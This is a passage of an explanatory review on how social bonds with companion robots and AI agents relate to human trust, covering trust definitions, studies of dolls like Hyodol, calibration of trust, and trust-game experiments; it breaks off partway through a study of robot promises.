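# Social bonding and trust between people and robots or AI agents

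## What trust and bonding mean between people and machines

A social robot is a machine that engages people through speech, gesture or touch, usually as a companion or helper. Chatbots and other conversational AI agents play similar roles without a body. People often grow fond of both, and psychologists, engineers and designers study whether that fondness also leads people to trust them. This matters in practice because many of these machines also give information, advice and reminders.

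Companion robots for older people combine the two roles openly. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* describes a robot that the Israeli firm Intuition Robotics makes for older Americans. The paper's stated hope is that the user's relationship with the robot will improve health, partly through reminders to stick to a treatment. In October 2026, UTMB (2026), a medical university in Texas, was recruiting older people to try ElliQ at home for reminders and wellness check-ins.

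### Fondness, belief and action

Hyodol, a soft Korean-speaking doll modelled on a grandchild, does a similar job. It reminds its owner about meals and medicine. According to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*, once the owner has taken their pills, it asks them to hold its hand. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park (2024) gave the doll to 41 Korean immigrants in the northeastern United States, all 65 or older. Six returned it within a week, and the other 35 lived with it for four months.

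One such owner might be a widow of 82 who takes three medicines a day. She may like the doll, in the sense that it amuses her. She may also have a *social bond* with it, an attachment that grows over repeated contact and shows when she seeks the doll's company, takes comfort from it and is distressed to be without it. She may believe that the doll means well by her. Separately, she may believe that it is accurate, so that her evening pill is due when the doll announces it. And she may take the pill at the reminder. This is *reliance*, acting on a machine's advice or help, and a visitor could observe it.

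None of these guarantees any other. She could take her pills when the doll reminded her and still think it ridiculous, or adore it and ignore its reminders. Some of the real owners had similarly mixed responses. One woman told Lee and colleagues that her heart warmed when Hyodol called her grandma, but she still gave it back. Others forgave it for giving wrong answers about the season or the weather. Their forgiveness is decent evidence of affection, but it doesn't show whether they would have relied on the doll's description of the weather when deciding what to wear.

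A growing bond is also a poor guide to whether people believe what a robot tells them. In *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, Lee, Baek and Park (2026) followed 12 people for eight months as they used a newer version of the Hyodol doll that runs on a chatbot. The users came to treat it less as a device and more as a companion, and the older ones spoke of it as something like family. The researchers had chosen these 12 because they talked to the robot nearly every day. The study analysed conversations and loneliness but not trust, so the results don't show whether the users believed the doll more in month eight than in month one.

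### What trust is, and what it rests on

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines *trust* as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Most later work borrows this definition from organisational research. Someone with nothing to lose does not need trust. Trust also differs from cooperation, since an employee will cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish cheating. Nor is trust the same as predictability, since staff can predict that a boss will always punish whoever brings bad news, and they keep bad news to themselves because they don't trust him with it.

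Mayer and colleagues also require that the truster see the trusted party as acting of its own volition. By their definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. A doll that plays recorded sentences meets this condition only to the extent that its owner sees it as an agent.

People differ in how readily they trust anyone. Beyond that, Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for trusting a particular party:

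- *Ability* is skill within some particular domain. A good analyst may be hopeless with customers, so the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until one adds "to do what?"
- *Benevolence* is the trusted party's good intentions toward the truster, as the truster perceives them, over and above any selfish motive.
- *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone is too little, since a person can be consistently selfish.

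Friendly design mostly aims at benevolence, which involves the trusted party's attachment to the truster. In Mayer and colleagues' example, a mentor is attached to a protégé and wants to help. This direction is easy to get backwards, as with the widow, who is the one attached to her doll. Her love may lead her to suppose that the doll cares for her in return, but researchers have to show that people make this inference. Benevolence alone is also not enough, because a kind mentor who does not understand the company can do real damage to a protégé's career.

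Willingness carries no risk until someone acts on it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with the risk they see in a situation, and act only if the trust is greater. So the widow might let Hyodol remind her to take a vitamin but check the label herself when the pill is for her heart, even though she trusts the doll equally both times.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applied these ideas to automated systems such as autopilots and plant controllers. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances permit. For example, an operator who trusts a controller may still leave it off because switching it on takes too long. Lee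 and See place trust slightly earlier than Mayer and colleagues do, as an attitude that precedes any willingness to act, but both accounts distinguish trust from behaviour.

For machines, Lee and See replace ability with *performance* (what the automation does, and how reliably), integrity with *process* (how it works) and benevolence with *purpose* (why its designers made it). The match between benevolence and purpose is the weakest, because automation has no intentions and, in their view, loyalty and benevolence are the most central elements of trust between people. Any good intentions must belong to the designers or be imagined by the user.

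Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, describe a philosophical objection to the idea of trusting robots. On this view, expecting a robot to perform well because it has done so before is only reliance. (In experiments, "reliance" usually means the act of relying on something rather than this expectation.) Real trust is confidence in another's goodwill, and it makes sense only toward someone who can freely choose to betray it and take the blame for doing so. A robot can do neither, so trust in a robot would really be trust in the experts behind it. Carli and Najjar accept much of this but doubt that anyone can talk people out of trusting robots, and they would rather ask how much trust is suitable, and for what purpose. That seems right, because the objection bears much more on whether trust in a robot makes sense than on whether people have it.

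### Head and heart, warmth and competence

Research on machines often distinguishes between cognitive and affective trust, a distinction McAllister (1995) introduced in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*. *Cognitive trust* rests on judging the other party competent and reliable, while *affective trust* rests on emotional closeness to the other party and the belief that it cares about the person trusting it. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) apply the distinction to AI in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*.

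The other distinction comes from work by the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues on how people size up strangers. An observer needs to know whether a stranger is friend or foe, and whether the stranger is able to act on those intentions. *Warmth* is perceived friendliness and good intent; *competence* is the perceived ability to do what one sets out to do. Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, apply the two dimensions to robots and match them to Mayer's ability and benevolence. Side by side, the schemes look like this:

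| Grounds in Mayer and colleagues | Machine version in Lee and See | Kind of trust it mainly supports | Fiske's dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Cognitive | Competence |
| Integrity | Process | Mostly cognitive | No clear place |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Affective | Warmth |

The rows simplify the facts, partly because the columns hold different kinds of things. Warmth is an impression, benevolence is a reason for trusting, and affective trust is a form of trust. A shop robot that greets every customer cheerfully may seem warm to a visitor without giving her any reason to think it has her interests at heart.

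Affective trust brings a worse complication because its definition includes emotional closeness. If people with a strong bond to a robot score high on affective trust, the score may partly measure the bond itself. Their cognitive trust or reliance is a more informative test of whether bonding and trust are related.

People's judgments of a robot's warmth, competence, benevolence and ability also overlap. In *The Effect of Trust and its Antecedents on Robot Acceptance*, Fischer, Kim and Hong (2023) showed 239 online participants a picture and description of Pepper, a humanoid robot, and collected all their ratings in one survey. Warmth was linked to trust about as much through ability (an indirect effect of 0.16) as through benevolence (0.13), and competence showed nearly the same pattern (0.18 and 0.14). If people judged these qualities separately, warmth should have been linked to trust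 through benevolence, and competence through ability. Integrity, which participants also rated, had no clear link of its own. The study is fairly weak evidence about causes, because no participant met the robot, the warmth and competence questions concerned how society views social robots in general, and a single survey cannot establish which impression came first. It is better evidence that people who rate a robot highly on one quality tend to rate it highly on others.

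The Hyodol owners distinguished even less between competence and warmth. When Lee and colleagues looked for clusters in their ratings, "reliable" and "competent" grouped with "compassionate" and "happy". Thirty-five people is a small sample for this analysis, but the interviews support the result, since owners described medicine and meal reminders as being cared for. Someone who spends most of the day alone may experience a well-timed reminder as care.

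Some researchers combine warmth and trust in a single measure. Samson and Zaleskiewicz averaged ratings of "friendly" and "trustworthy", which correlated at 0.79, to check whether their descriptions of a partner had conveyed warmth. That is reasonable for a check, but a warmth score that includes trustworthiness can't be used as evidence that warmth produces trust.

### Why machines get social treatment at all

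*Anthropomorphism* is an observer's attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphic design* is a maker's use of human-like looks, voice, movement, language or a name in a machine. Christoforakos and colleagues presented one Pepper robot with high and low levels of anthropomorphic design. In some videos it had a name, spoke aloud and pointed; in others it was nameless and silent and displayed its answers on a tablet. The name, speech and pointing are each a *social cue*, a single feature that suggests a social partner. Small talk and expressions of sympathy are also social cues.

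Social cues can lose their effect over time. One woman who returned her Hyodol robot had adored it at first, until she noticed it repeating the same phrases. "Then I realize it's a robot," she said.

People nevertheless respond to slight social cues from machines. Clifford Nass and his collaborators found that people apply to computers the social rules they use with each other, and need not believe the computer is a person to do so. This result is known as "computers are social actors". In one example that Lee and See give, dominant people preferred software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Each group liked the program whose manner resembled its own, much as people like others who resemble them.

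Findings about trust between people apply only partly to trust in machines. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller. Some participants thought the controller was another human operator, and their decision to hand over control depended on how they thought others saw them. Among participants who knew it was a machine, the decision did not depend on this and followed their trust in the controller more closely. One explanation is that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel that it stays with them when the partner is a machine.

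### How researchers measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. Fischer and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with statements such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation" for trust, "I feel very confident about the robot's skills" for ability, and "sound principles seem to guide the robot's behavior" for integrity. For benevolence, participants rated a statement that other people's needs and desires are very important to the robot, but it is hard to know what someone means by agreeing with this.

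Economists measure trust with games in which a participant sends money to a partner, who may or may not send any back. The amount sent is real behaviour, but it mostly reflects the participant's guess about the partner's intentions, and is little guide to whether the participant would trust the partner to be right about a drug dose. The stakes can also be tiny. In the version Samson and Zaleskiewicz used, the participant's whole starting sum was worth ten pence. They call such games too stylised to capture every side of trust, and warn that the results do not always predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

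A third approach to measuring trust is to watch whether people follow a machine's advice or hand it a task. This comes closest to what matters in practice. But it measures reliance, and people also rely on machines for reasons other than trust, such as being busy, doubting their own judgment, or having no alternative.

These instruments differ so much that a rise on one need not appear on another, and some studies have found that it did not. In research by Dzindolet and colleagues, reviewed by Lee and See, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then neglected the automated aids more. Georganta and Ulfert, as summarised by Samson and Zaleskiewicz, found that people introduced to a new teammate felt less affective trust when it was an AI than when it was a human, but their cognitive trust and trusting behaviour were the same. In a study by Kulms and Kopp, cited by Christoforakos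 and colleagues, human-likeness raised the trust that people reported, but the quality of the advice seemed to matter more for what they did. A friendly manner could easily raise scores on questions about caring without affecting the decision to take a pill, or raise every measure a little, or change behaviour only when the stakes are low.

To compare results across such different scales, researchers use an effect size, written *d* or *g*. It is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores around their average. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

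In the Hyodol study, for example, 24 owners chose to keep the doll after four months and 11 returned it. The keepers had rated its warmth and competence at 4.59 out of 5 on average and the returners at 3.17, a very large difference (Lee and colleagues report *d* = 1.72). The groups differed by only 0.33 on the change in self-reported medicine-taking, the study's nearest measure of reliance, which is well within what chance could produce. With groups this small, a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.0, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of fondness on medicine-taking. The study also had no comparison group without a doll, and the keepers differed from the returners in other ways. Nine of the 24 keepers reported a diagnosis of depression and none of the returners did, and a third of the keepers were men, while all the returners were women.

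### Trusting a machine the right amount

More trust is better only if the machine is reliable enough to warrant it. *Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the machine is at the task; Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe it as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds the machine's reliability, and *distrust* is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See give examples of both. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned aboard the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

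Good calibration also depends on the resolution and specificity of people's trust. Lee and See define *resolution* as how far trust changes when a machine's capability changes, and *specificity* as how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. A Hyodol owner needs fairly specific trust, because the doll's reminders run on a preset schedule and can be right almost every time, while its remarks about the weather were sometimes wrong. An owner who thinks of the doll as a good grandchild, and judges it reliable or unreliable as a whole, will probably trust the reminders too little or the weather remarks too much. If the doll's charm then leads her to trust it more, this helps her if she had been ignoring sound reminders but harms her if she had already been believing its mistakes.

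## Theories of how a bond could raise trust

The widow's fondness for her doll could lead her to trust its medicine reminders in several ways. The doll's friendly manner might persuade her that it means well. Months of good contact might build emotional trust, or her affection might lead her to overlook the doll's mistakes. These mechanisms affect different kinds of trust at different speeds, so evidence for one may do little to support the others.

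### Inferring good intentions from a friendly manner

Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, describes how friendliness could lead to trust. Among people, friendly and cooperative behaviour is fairly good evidence of a cooperative attitude. It sometimes misleads, but if it usually did, people could not trust each other. Designers build social robots to copy this behaviour. Users then respond to the robots much as they would to a friendly person, and come to trust them.

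This could happen within minutes and may not involve a bond, because it requires only an impression of the robot, not a history with it. If the theory is right, ratings of the robot's benevolence should rise first, and belief in its accuracy should rise less, unless a good impression of one quality improves impressions of the others. The effect should also be larger where the robot's intentions matter. A user deciding whether to tell a robot a secret has to consider its purpose and whom it serves. These matter less to a user asking for the time, who mostly needs the robot's clock to be right.

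Emotion may strengthen the inference. *Theory of Robot Communication* (2018) describes Elly Konijn's Theory of Affective Bonding, which grew out of her research on fiction. She found that a fictional scene seems more real to viewers when it stirs real emotions. The theory, applied to robots, is that a user can either reflect, remembering that a programmer wrote the robot's lines, or respond emotionally to the robot as a partner in its own right, and may switch quickly between the two. Loneliness favours the emotional response, so lonely users should be the most likely to believe that a robot means well.

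### Trust that grows with acquaintance

Other theories start from working relationships between people. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) reviews several, including an influential one by Lewicki and Bunker. In that model, people begin with *calculus-based trust*, weighing what they could gain from a relationship against what they would lose if cheated. Repeated and varied contact then produces *knowledge-based trust*, as each learns to predict the other. (Mayer and colleagues would call some of this predictability rather than trust.) A few relationships go on to *identification-based trust*, in which the two share aims and affection and each could safely act on the other's behalf. Most relationships never reach this stage, and many don't need to, such as that between a customer and a dry cleaner, where both expect only clean clothes at a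 fair price.

Denise Rousseau and her colleagues proposed a simpler sequence in *Not so different after all* (1998). Trust rests mostly on calculation at first, and *relational trust* gradually makes up a larger share. When the other party proves reliable, people come to expect good intentions from them. Frequent contact over a longer period then creates attachments based on "reciprocated interpersonal care and concern". McAllister's research on managers fits this order, since it suggests that cognitive trust comes before affective trust.

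For the widow, the sequence might start with several weeks of punctual reminders. She comes to expect them, then to feel looked after, and eventually to trust the doll partly because of what it means to her. On this account, users of a charming but unreliable robot should not get past the early stages, and an hour in a laboratory is too short to produce this kind of affective trust. The account also makes correlations hard to interpret, because trust helps to create the bond before the bond adds to trust. A finding that attached users trust their robots more would fit either direction of causation.

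It is less clear that the last stage can happen with a machine. In research by Rusbult and colleagues on close relationships, a person who depends on a partner becomes more committed and more willing to make sacrifices. The partner notices the sacrifices, trusts that person more, and becomes more willing to depend on them. A robot has nothing to sacrifice and can at most behave as if it cared, so the user would have to imagine its side of the reciprocity.

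Even among people, the evidence for distinct stages is fairly weak. Lewicki and Stevenson's questionnaire separated the three forms of trust, but the forms were moderately correlated and the results for knowledge-based trust were inconsistent. McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi later dropped calculus-based trust because it could not be measured consistently across different kinds of relationship. Two other teams found that people's answers about cognitive and affective trust were almost indistinguishable. One longitudinal study showed trust developing over time, but Lewicki and colleagues criticize most research for measuring trust only once.

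Trust can also start high between strangers. Members of surgical teams and cockpit crews often work well with people they have never met because everyone knows what each role requires. Researchers call this *swift trust*. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, expect something similar in emergencies, when a firefighter may have to work with an unfamiliar robot. The firefighter's trust might come from previous dealings with the service that supplied the robot.

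### Attachment theory and machines

*Attachment theory*, which John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed by studying infants and their carers, concerns the security that a bond provides. A frightened child looks for a particular adult and calms down when close to them, so the adult is a *safe haven*. When nothing is wrong, the child explores more freely if that adult is available, so the adult is also a *secure base*. Ainsworth listed five marks of an affectional bond: it lasts, it matters emotionally, it is with one irreplaceable individual, the person wants to stay close, and separation causes distress. She counted such a bond as an attachment only if the person also seeks security from the other.

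If people form such attachments to robots, they must trust them in at least a narrow sense. Someone who reaches for a robot when frightened presumably expects it to be there and to help. But this is trust in the robot as a source of comfort, and it implies nothing about whether the robot can correctly state the dose of a drug.

Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, argue that researchers have yet to show an attachment to a robot by their criteria. They ask whether a person's tie to a robot shows the marks of an affectional bond, whether the person prefers this robot to a matching one, whether the robot changes the person's bodily state, and whether the person seeks it out for security. An attachment has to include security, while what they call an *affective social bond* has to include an effect on the body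 that depends on that particular robot.

No human-robot pair in the published studies examined had met both requirements for an affective social bond, preference and bodily effect. The best evidence of preference comes from owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO, who paid independent repairers to keep their own dogs running when they could have had working replacements. The best evidence of a bodily effect comes from different studies. Many other studies were too short. Of the thirty studies in a review by Mitchell and Jeon, sixteen lasted less than a day. One experiment that reported "bonding" had 16 participants answer a single question after two robot speeches of under three minutes each.

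This standard is demanding. A widow who misses her doll has some sort of tie to it, whether or not anyone has measured her heart rate. Rabb and colleagues prefer a scale from weak to strong attachment, which would include her. Khan and Blagrove reply that comfort, preference and security need not rise and fall together, so a single scale doesn't show which of them a study found. Their objection holds at least for trust, because a study that measured only liking can't test a theory about security.

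### Softening the blow of a failure

A bond might do little for trust while a robot works well, and matter mainly when the robot fails. People generally lose trust faster than they gain it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) puts the loss from a failure at about 1.5 times the gain from a success. At that ratio, a robot has to succeed about 60% of the time to keep trust steady. If a bond halved the loss from each failure and left the gain from each success unchanged, the robot would need to succeed only about 43% of the time. The halving is a hypothetical figure, used here only to illustrate the effect.

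De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, use the term *relationship equity* for the goodwill that builds up between a person and a robot, and expect it to shape trust over time. Khan (2026), in *What Are We Measuring?*, suggests two ways a bond could limit the damage a failure does to trust. First, the presence of a bonded partner dampens stress responses, so an error by a familiar robot may feel less threatening than the same error by an unfamiliar one. Second, someone with a long history of good contact with a robot weighs one mistake against that history, and tends to blame circumstances instead of the robot's character, as people do with those they love.

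These two mechanisms should produce different responses to an error. If the bodily one is at work, bonded users should show a smaller stress response when the error occurs. If interpretation matters more, their stress response might be the same as other users', but they should explain the error differently. Most of the biological evidence concerns people and animals facing threats, though, so it may not apply to minor errors such as a wrong weather forecast.

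A bond could also lower trust when a robot fails. The philosopher Richard Holton holds that we feel betrayed when someone we trust lets us down, but only disappointed when a machine fails. If a bond leads people to treat a robot as a friend, the robot's failures could hurt them more.

Buffering would lower what Lee and See call the resolution of trust, because trust would fall less when the machine gets worse. This would help the user if the failure was a fluke, but harm her if it was the start of a decline.

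### Khan's case against using trust to measure closeness

Khan thinks bonds protect trust, but he argues that the two are different and that using trust scores to measure closeness is a category error. He defines trust as a judgment about whether a robot will perform reliably. This judgment changes quickly in response to what the robot does and can drop sharply after one conspicuous failure. A bond builds slowly through repeated pleasant contact, and its signs are largely involuntary. The person's body is calmer around the robot, they stay closer to it, and their movements synchronize with its movements. Khan holds that trust determines whether a person relies on the robot at a given moment, and that a bond keeps the relationship steady over time.

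His clearest examples come from human relationships. Parents bond with infants who have done nothing to earn trust, and stay bonded to grown children they have learned not to depend on. Some people remain attached to a partner they no longer trust. An owner may trust a robot vacuum cleaner and feel nothing for it. Conversely, some care-home residents become distressed when staff take away PARO, a robot seal. PARO performs no task whose reliability they could judge, so almost none of the questions on a trust questionnaire would apply.

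Khan finds the confusion even in research explicitly about attachment. He cites a review by Yang and Oshio, who noted that studies of attachment to AI often ask about trust, competence or positive feeling instead. In an experiment by Miller and colleagues, people let a household robot come closer as they learned to trust it, and the researchers treated distance and trust as parts of one process. If distance is instead a sign of bonding, this approach would miss a person who stays close to a robot while trusting it less.

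He therefore proposes two scales, one for the bond and one for trust, which give four states:

- *Avoidance* is a weak bond with low trust. Every relationship begins here, and returns here if early failures destroy trust before a bond has formed. Khan's example is an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, in which 240 people worked with a robot that repeatedly let them down. It apologised, denied, explained or promised, but none of these fully restored its trustworthiness in their eyes.
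- *Functional* relationships combine a weak bond with high trust. Robinette and colleagues staged a mock emergency in which every one of their 26 participants went where a robot led them, even though half of them had just watched it do its job badly.
- *Dependence* is a strong bond with low trust. The mild example is a group of families who kept a reading robot after their children had outgrown it. The harmful one, which is hypothetical, is an older person in care who still believes a robot's reminders out of attachment after it has stopped being reliable.
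- *Symbiosis* is a strong bond with high trust, and Khan's ideal. The nearest he comes to an example is a two-month school trial by Kanda and colleagues, in which children who interacted more with a robot reported stronger relationships with it. He says no study has deliberately aimed at this state.

Khan describes trust as closely tracking recent performance, which doesn't fit well with the emergency experiment, where even the people who had just seen the robot perform badly followed it. They may have trusted it anyway, or they may have followed it because they had no better idea where to go.

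A more basic problem with dependence is that neither of Khan's scales measures the robot's reliability. An older person who takes an unreliable robot's reminders at face value has high but undeserved trust, not low trust in any ordinary sense. The families with the outgrown robot had stopped needing it, which is different from distrusting it. A user who loves an unreliable robot but checks everything it tells her is in much less danger than one who loves it and believes it, and Khan's scheme would need a third scale to distinguish them.

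For dependence, he recommends that the robot make its errors and uncertainty plain or alert a carer, which seems sensible. For functional relationships, he recommends that robots encourage a bond, because trust without one is fragile. But in his example, people already trusted the robot more than its record warranted. If bonds do buffer trust, adding one would make that mistake harder to correct.

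### Measuring a bond without asking about it

Khan described the three bodily and behavioural measures in detail in an earlier paper, *Towards Operationalizing Social Bonding in Human-Robot Dyads* (2023). For stress, researchers could record heart rate, skin conductance or pupil size, and see whether the robot's presence calms the person more as the months go by. For distance, he would use cameras to track people during ordinary interaction, because asking them to say "stop" as a robot approaches makes them think about a distance they normally keep unconsciously. For synchrony, observers could code whether a person's gestures, gaze or pitch of voice match the robot's within a few seconds. He gives synchrony the lowest priority because the coding is laborious.

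In each case he would compare each person with themselves over many sessions. Height, culture and social anxiety all affect how close someone stands to a robot, so a steady narrowing of that distance from month to month is more informative than a single reading of 40 centimetres.

Even so, none of the three is specific to bonding. The 2023 paper notes that synchrony is associated with both greater trust and closer bonds, and Webb and Hunt propose movement synchrony as a measure of trust that a robot could use during a mission. Researchers could therefore interpret the same observation as either bonding or trust. A calming effect is also ambiguous, because holding a pleasant robot may simply be relaxing. In a study by Imamura and colleagues, which Khan and Blagrove discuss, levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell both in people who owned the robot and in people who did not.

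Khan and Blagrove propose comparing a person's own robot with an identical one that lacks their shared history. Researchers can only approximate this comparison with animals such as voles, because no two are identical. They can copy a robot exactly, then erase its memories or move them to another unit.

### Whether separate things can still affect each other

Khan calls bonding and trust independent, and his examples show that either can exist without the other. That is a good reason not to use one as a measure of the other. But one could still cause the other, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do.

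His own theory of buffering makes trust depend partly on the bond. If it is right, when two people see the same robot make the same mistake, the more attached one should keep more of her trust. The bond would then be one of several causes of trust, and probably a minor one until something goes wrong.

Khan's separation of bonding from trust also comes partly from his definitions. He treats trust as a judgment of reliability, and says that even affective trust is an appraisal of a partner and not a physiological tie. That is reasonable, but bonding and trust overlap under the broader definition of affective trust, which includes emotional closeness.

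Khan says he knows of no longitudinal study that has recorded his bodily and behavioural measures alongside a validated trust questionnaire. An informative study would randomly assign people a warm or a plain robot, keep the error rates equal, and measure bond and trust repeatedly to see which changed first. Equal error rates are essential because reliability could raise both bond and trust. In Belpaeme and colleagues' study of children, those who called the robot a stranger or an acquaintance had mostly seen it malfunction. The malfunctions may have made them feel less close to it.

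### Whether anyone can trust a machine at all

All these theories assume that people can trust machines, which some philosophers deny. They argue that trust requires goodwill, which robots lack. Sweeney illustrates several versions of this objection with a ladder. A person can rely on a ladder, but on Holton's view she can't trust it, because it would make no sense to feel betrayed if it broke. Russell Hardin holds that we trust people when they have reason to count our interests among their own, and a ladder has no interests. For Collin O'Neil, trust resembles a gift that the trusted person should appreciate, and a ladder can't appreciate anything. If robots are like ladders in these respects, the widow relies on her doll but only imagines that she trusts it.

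Mark Coeckelbergh replies that trust depends on appearances. People trust robots that seem to talk, choose and take part in social life, much as they trust other people who do so. Jonathan Tallant accepts that appearances can produce trust but denies that they justify it. He imagines a five-year-old, Wiley, whose sister tricks him into believing that his blackboard is writing to him. Wiley would blame the blackboard and resent it if it let him down, so he trusts it, but his trust is unjustified.

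Sweeney's position lies between these. She thinks robot owners differ from Wiley because they know, at some level, that the robot is a product. An owner might name her PARO Snowy, invent a personality for it and enjoy its company, but could still step back and see a machine. Sweeney calls this *fictional dualism*. A software change could make the machine unreliable, or make it send her conversations to a marketing company, while Snowy stayed just as affectionate. So the owner may trust Snowy only as long as she has separate grounds for thinking the product does what its maker advertises.

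This is a strong argument about when trust is justified. A person's kindness usually reflects an attitude, while a manufacturer can give the same kind manner to a good robot or a bad one. Sweeney's claims about what owners do are less well supported. She quotes people who lived with a rabbit-like robot, but most of them describe missing it or talking to it, and only one mentions trusting it. People who know that a robot is a product may also forget this when it matters, and many of PARO's users have dementia.

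Carli and Najjar think the tendency to trust robots is too natural to remove, and want designers to look for the minimum level of trust that lets people use a machine effectively and safely. They would put more effort into trustworthiness because engineers can measure and improve it directly. Webb and Hunt similarly aim for "good enough" trust in search-and-rescue robots. When a task needs more trust than a team has in its robot, one of their solutions is to give a human more control, which reduces the trust required. For the widow, a pill box with labelled compartments might serve the same purpose by letting her check the doll's reminder herself.

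## Experiments that vary how well-meaning a machine appears

If a friendly manner raises trust by suggesting good intentions, as Sweeney proposes, then people should trust a machine more when they think it means well. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to a machine that seems well-meaning or to one that seems ill-meaning. Because the two groups differ only by chance at the start, a clear difference in trust afterwards must come from how the researchers presented the machine. It is harder to tell which part of the presentation caused the difference.

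### Sending money to an AI partner

In the *trust game* that Samson and Zaleskiewicz used, two players each began with 10 tokens. The sender could transfer any number of them to the receiver, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. The receiver then chose how many tokens to return.

Suppose the sender transfers 6 tokens, so that the receiver gets 18. If the receiver returns 6, a third of the tripled sum, the sender breaks even with 10 tokens. The sender ends with 13 if the receiver returns 9, and with 4 if the receiver returns nothing. The break-even share is a third for any transfer, so a sender who cares only about money should send tokens only if they expect the receiver to return at least that share. The pair earn the most if the sender transfers everything, which turns their combined 20 tokens into 40, but the receiver does not have to share the gain.

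Four hundred American adults each played one round as sender after reading a very short description of the receiver. They read that the receiver was either a human or an AI agent, that it was either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself, and that its skill at the game was either 10 out of 10 or 1 out of 10.

The stated motive made a large difference. Participants sent an average of 6.32 tokens to a well-meaning AI and 6.31 to a well-meaning human, but 3.47 to a self-interested AI and 4.85 to a self-interested human. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that motive would matter more with humans and skill more with AI. Instead, good intentions raised transfers by 2.85 tokens for AI partners and 1.46 for humans, while the effect of skill did not clearly differ between the two.

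The general effect of motive is solid, and accounts for about a tenth of the variation in transfers. The extra effect for AI is much less secure. It accounts for about one per cent of the variation and ran against the prediction. Its *p*-value is 0.04, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100. By contrast, in an earlier study by the same two researchers, *Warmth and Competence in Human-AI Agent Interactions* (2025), participants read short stories about trusting AI agents, human experts and friends, and warmth and competence both counted for less with AI than with humans.

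Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that a self-interested AI raises fears of machines that pursue their own goals against humanity. They didn't measure fear, and more ordinary explanations are possible. For example, people may assume that even a selfish human would feel awkward about returning nothing, while a machine described as wanting what is best for itself will keep every token.

Skill had a small effect. Participants sent 5.56 tokens to experts and 4.89 to novices, although they clearly noticed the difference. Returning money takes no skill, so this is weak evidence that competence generally matters less than good intentions.

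### Inferring a computer's motives from its play

In *A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust* (Kulms and Kopp, 2018), participants had to infer a computer's motive from how it played. Eighty German students took turns with the computer to place blocks in a puzzle game similar to Tetris. In each round, one player placed a simple block worth 5 points and the other a more awkward one worth 10, and the student could suggest which block the computer should take. The unselfish computer accepted any suggestion, while the selfish one always insisted on the 10-point block. The computer's skill also varied, independently of its selfishness. It either placed its blocks well or chose the worst position available, which made it impossible to win the bonus for solving the puzzle together.

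Each student then received four tokens and could keep them or give some to the same computer. A token doubled in value when given away, and the student believed the computer faced the same choice. Kulms and Kopp scored giving on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving to the skilful computer averaged 4.00 if it had been unselfish and 2.50 if it had been selfish, an effect size of roughly 1.1. Giving to the unskilful computer averaged 2.45 if it had been unselfish and 2.10 if it had been selfish, a difference that chance could easily explain.

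So unselfishness helped a computer very little if it played badly. This is odd, because a computer doesn't need to be good at puzzles to hand over tokens. Students also rated a computer as colder for playing badly, by about as much as for being selfish. Kulms and Kopp note that bad play can look like a strategy for holding down the other player's score. Some students may have mistaken incompetence for spite, or they may just have been annoyed. Either way, people who have to infer a machine's intentions from its behaviour also take into account how well it performs.

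Performance doesn't always help, though. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, had people play a game called Coins with artificial agents that had learned to play either selfishly or generously. According to Samson and Zaleskiewicz, people found the generous agents warmer and preferred them as partners, but they also preferred agents that seemed incompetent. Perhaps the competent agents seemed greedy in that game.

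### Promises from a robot

A machine can also say what it intends to do. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, tested whether people believe such statements, using a different version of the trust game with 162 students in Pisa. The student could opt out, which gave both players €5, or stay in and let the partner decide. The partner could then take €14 and leave the student with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave the student a five-in-six chance of €12. Staying in was therefore worth €10 on average if the partner rolled, so a student interested only in money should have stayed in if they thought the partner was more likely than not to roll.

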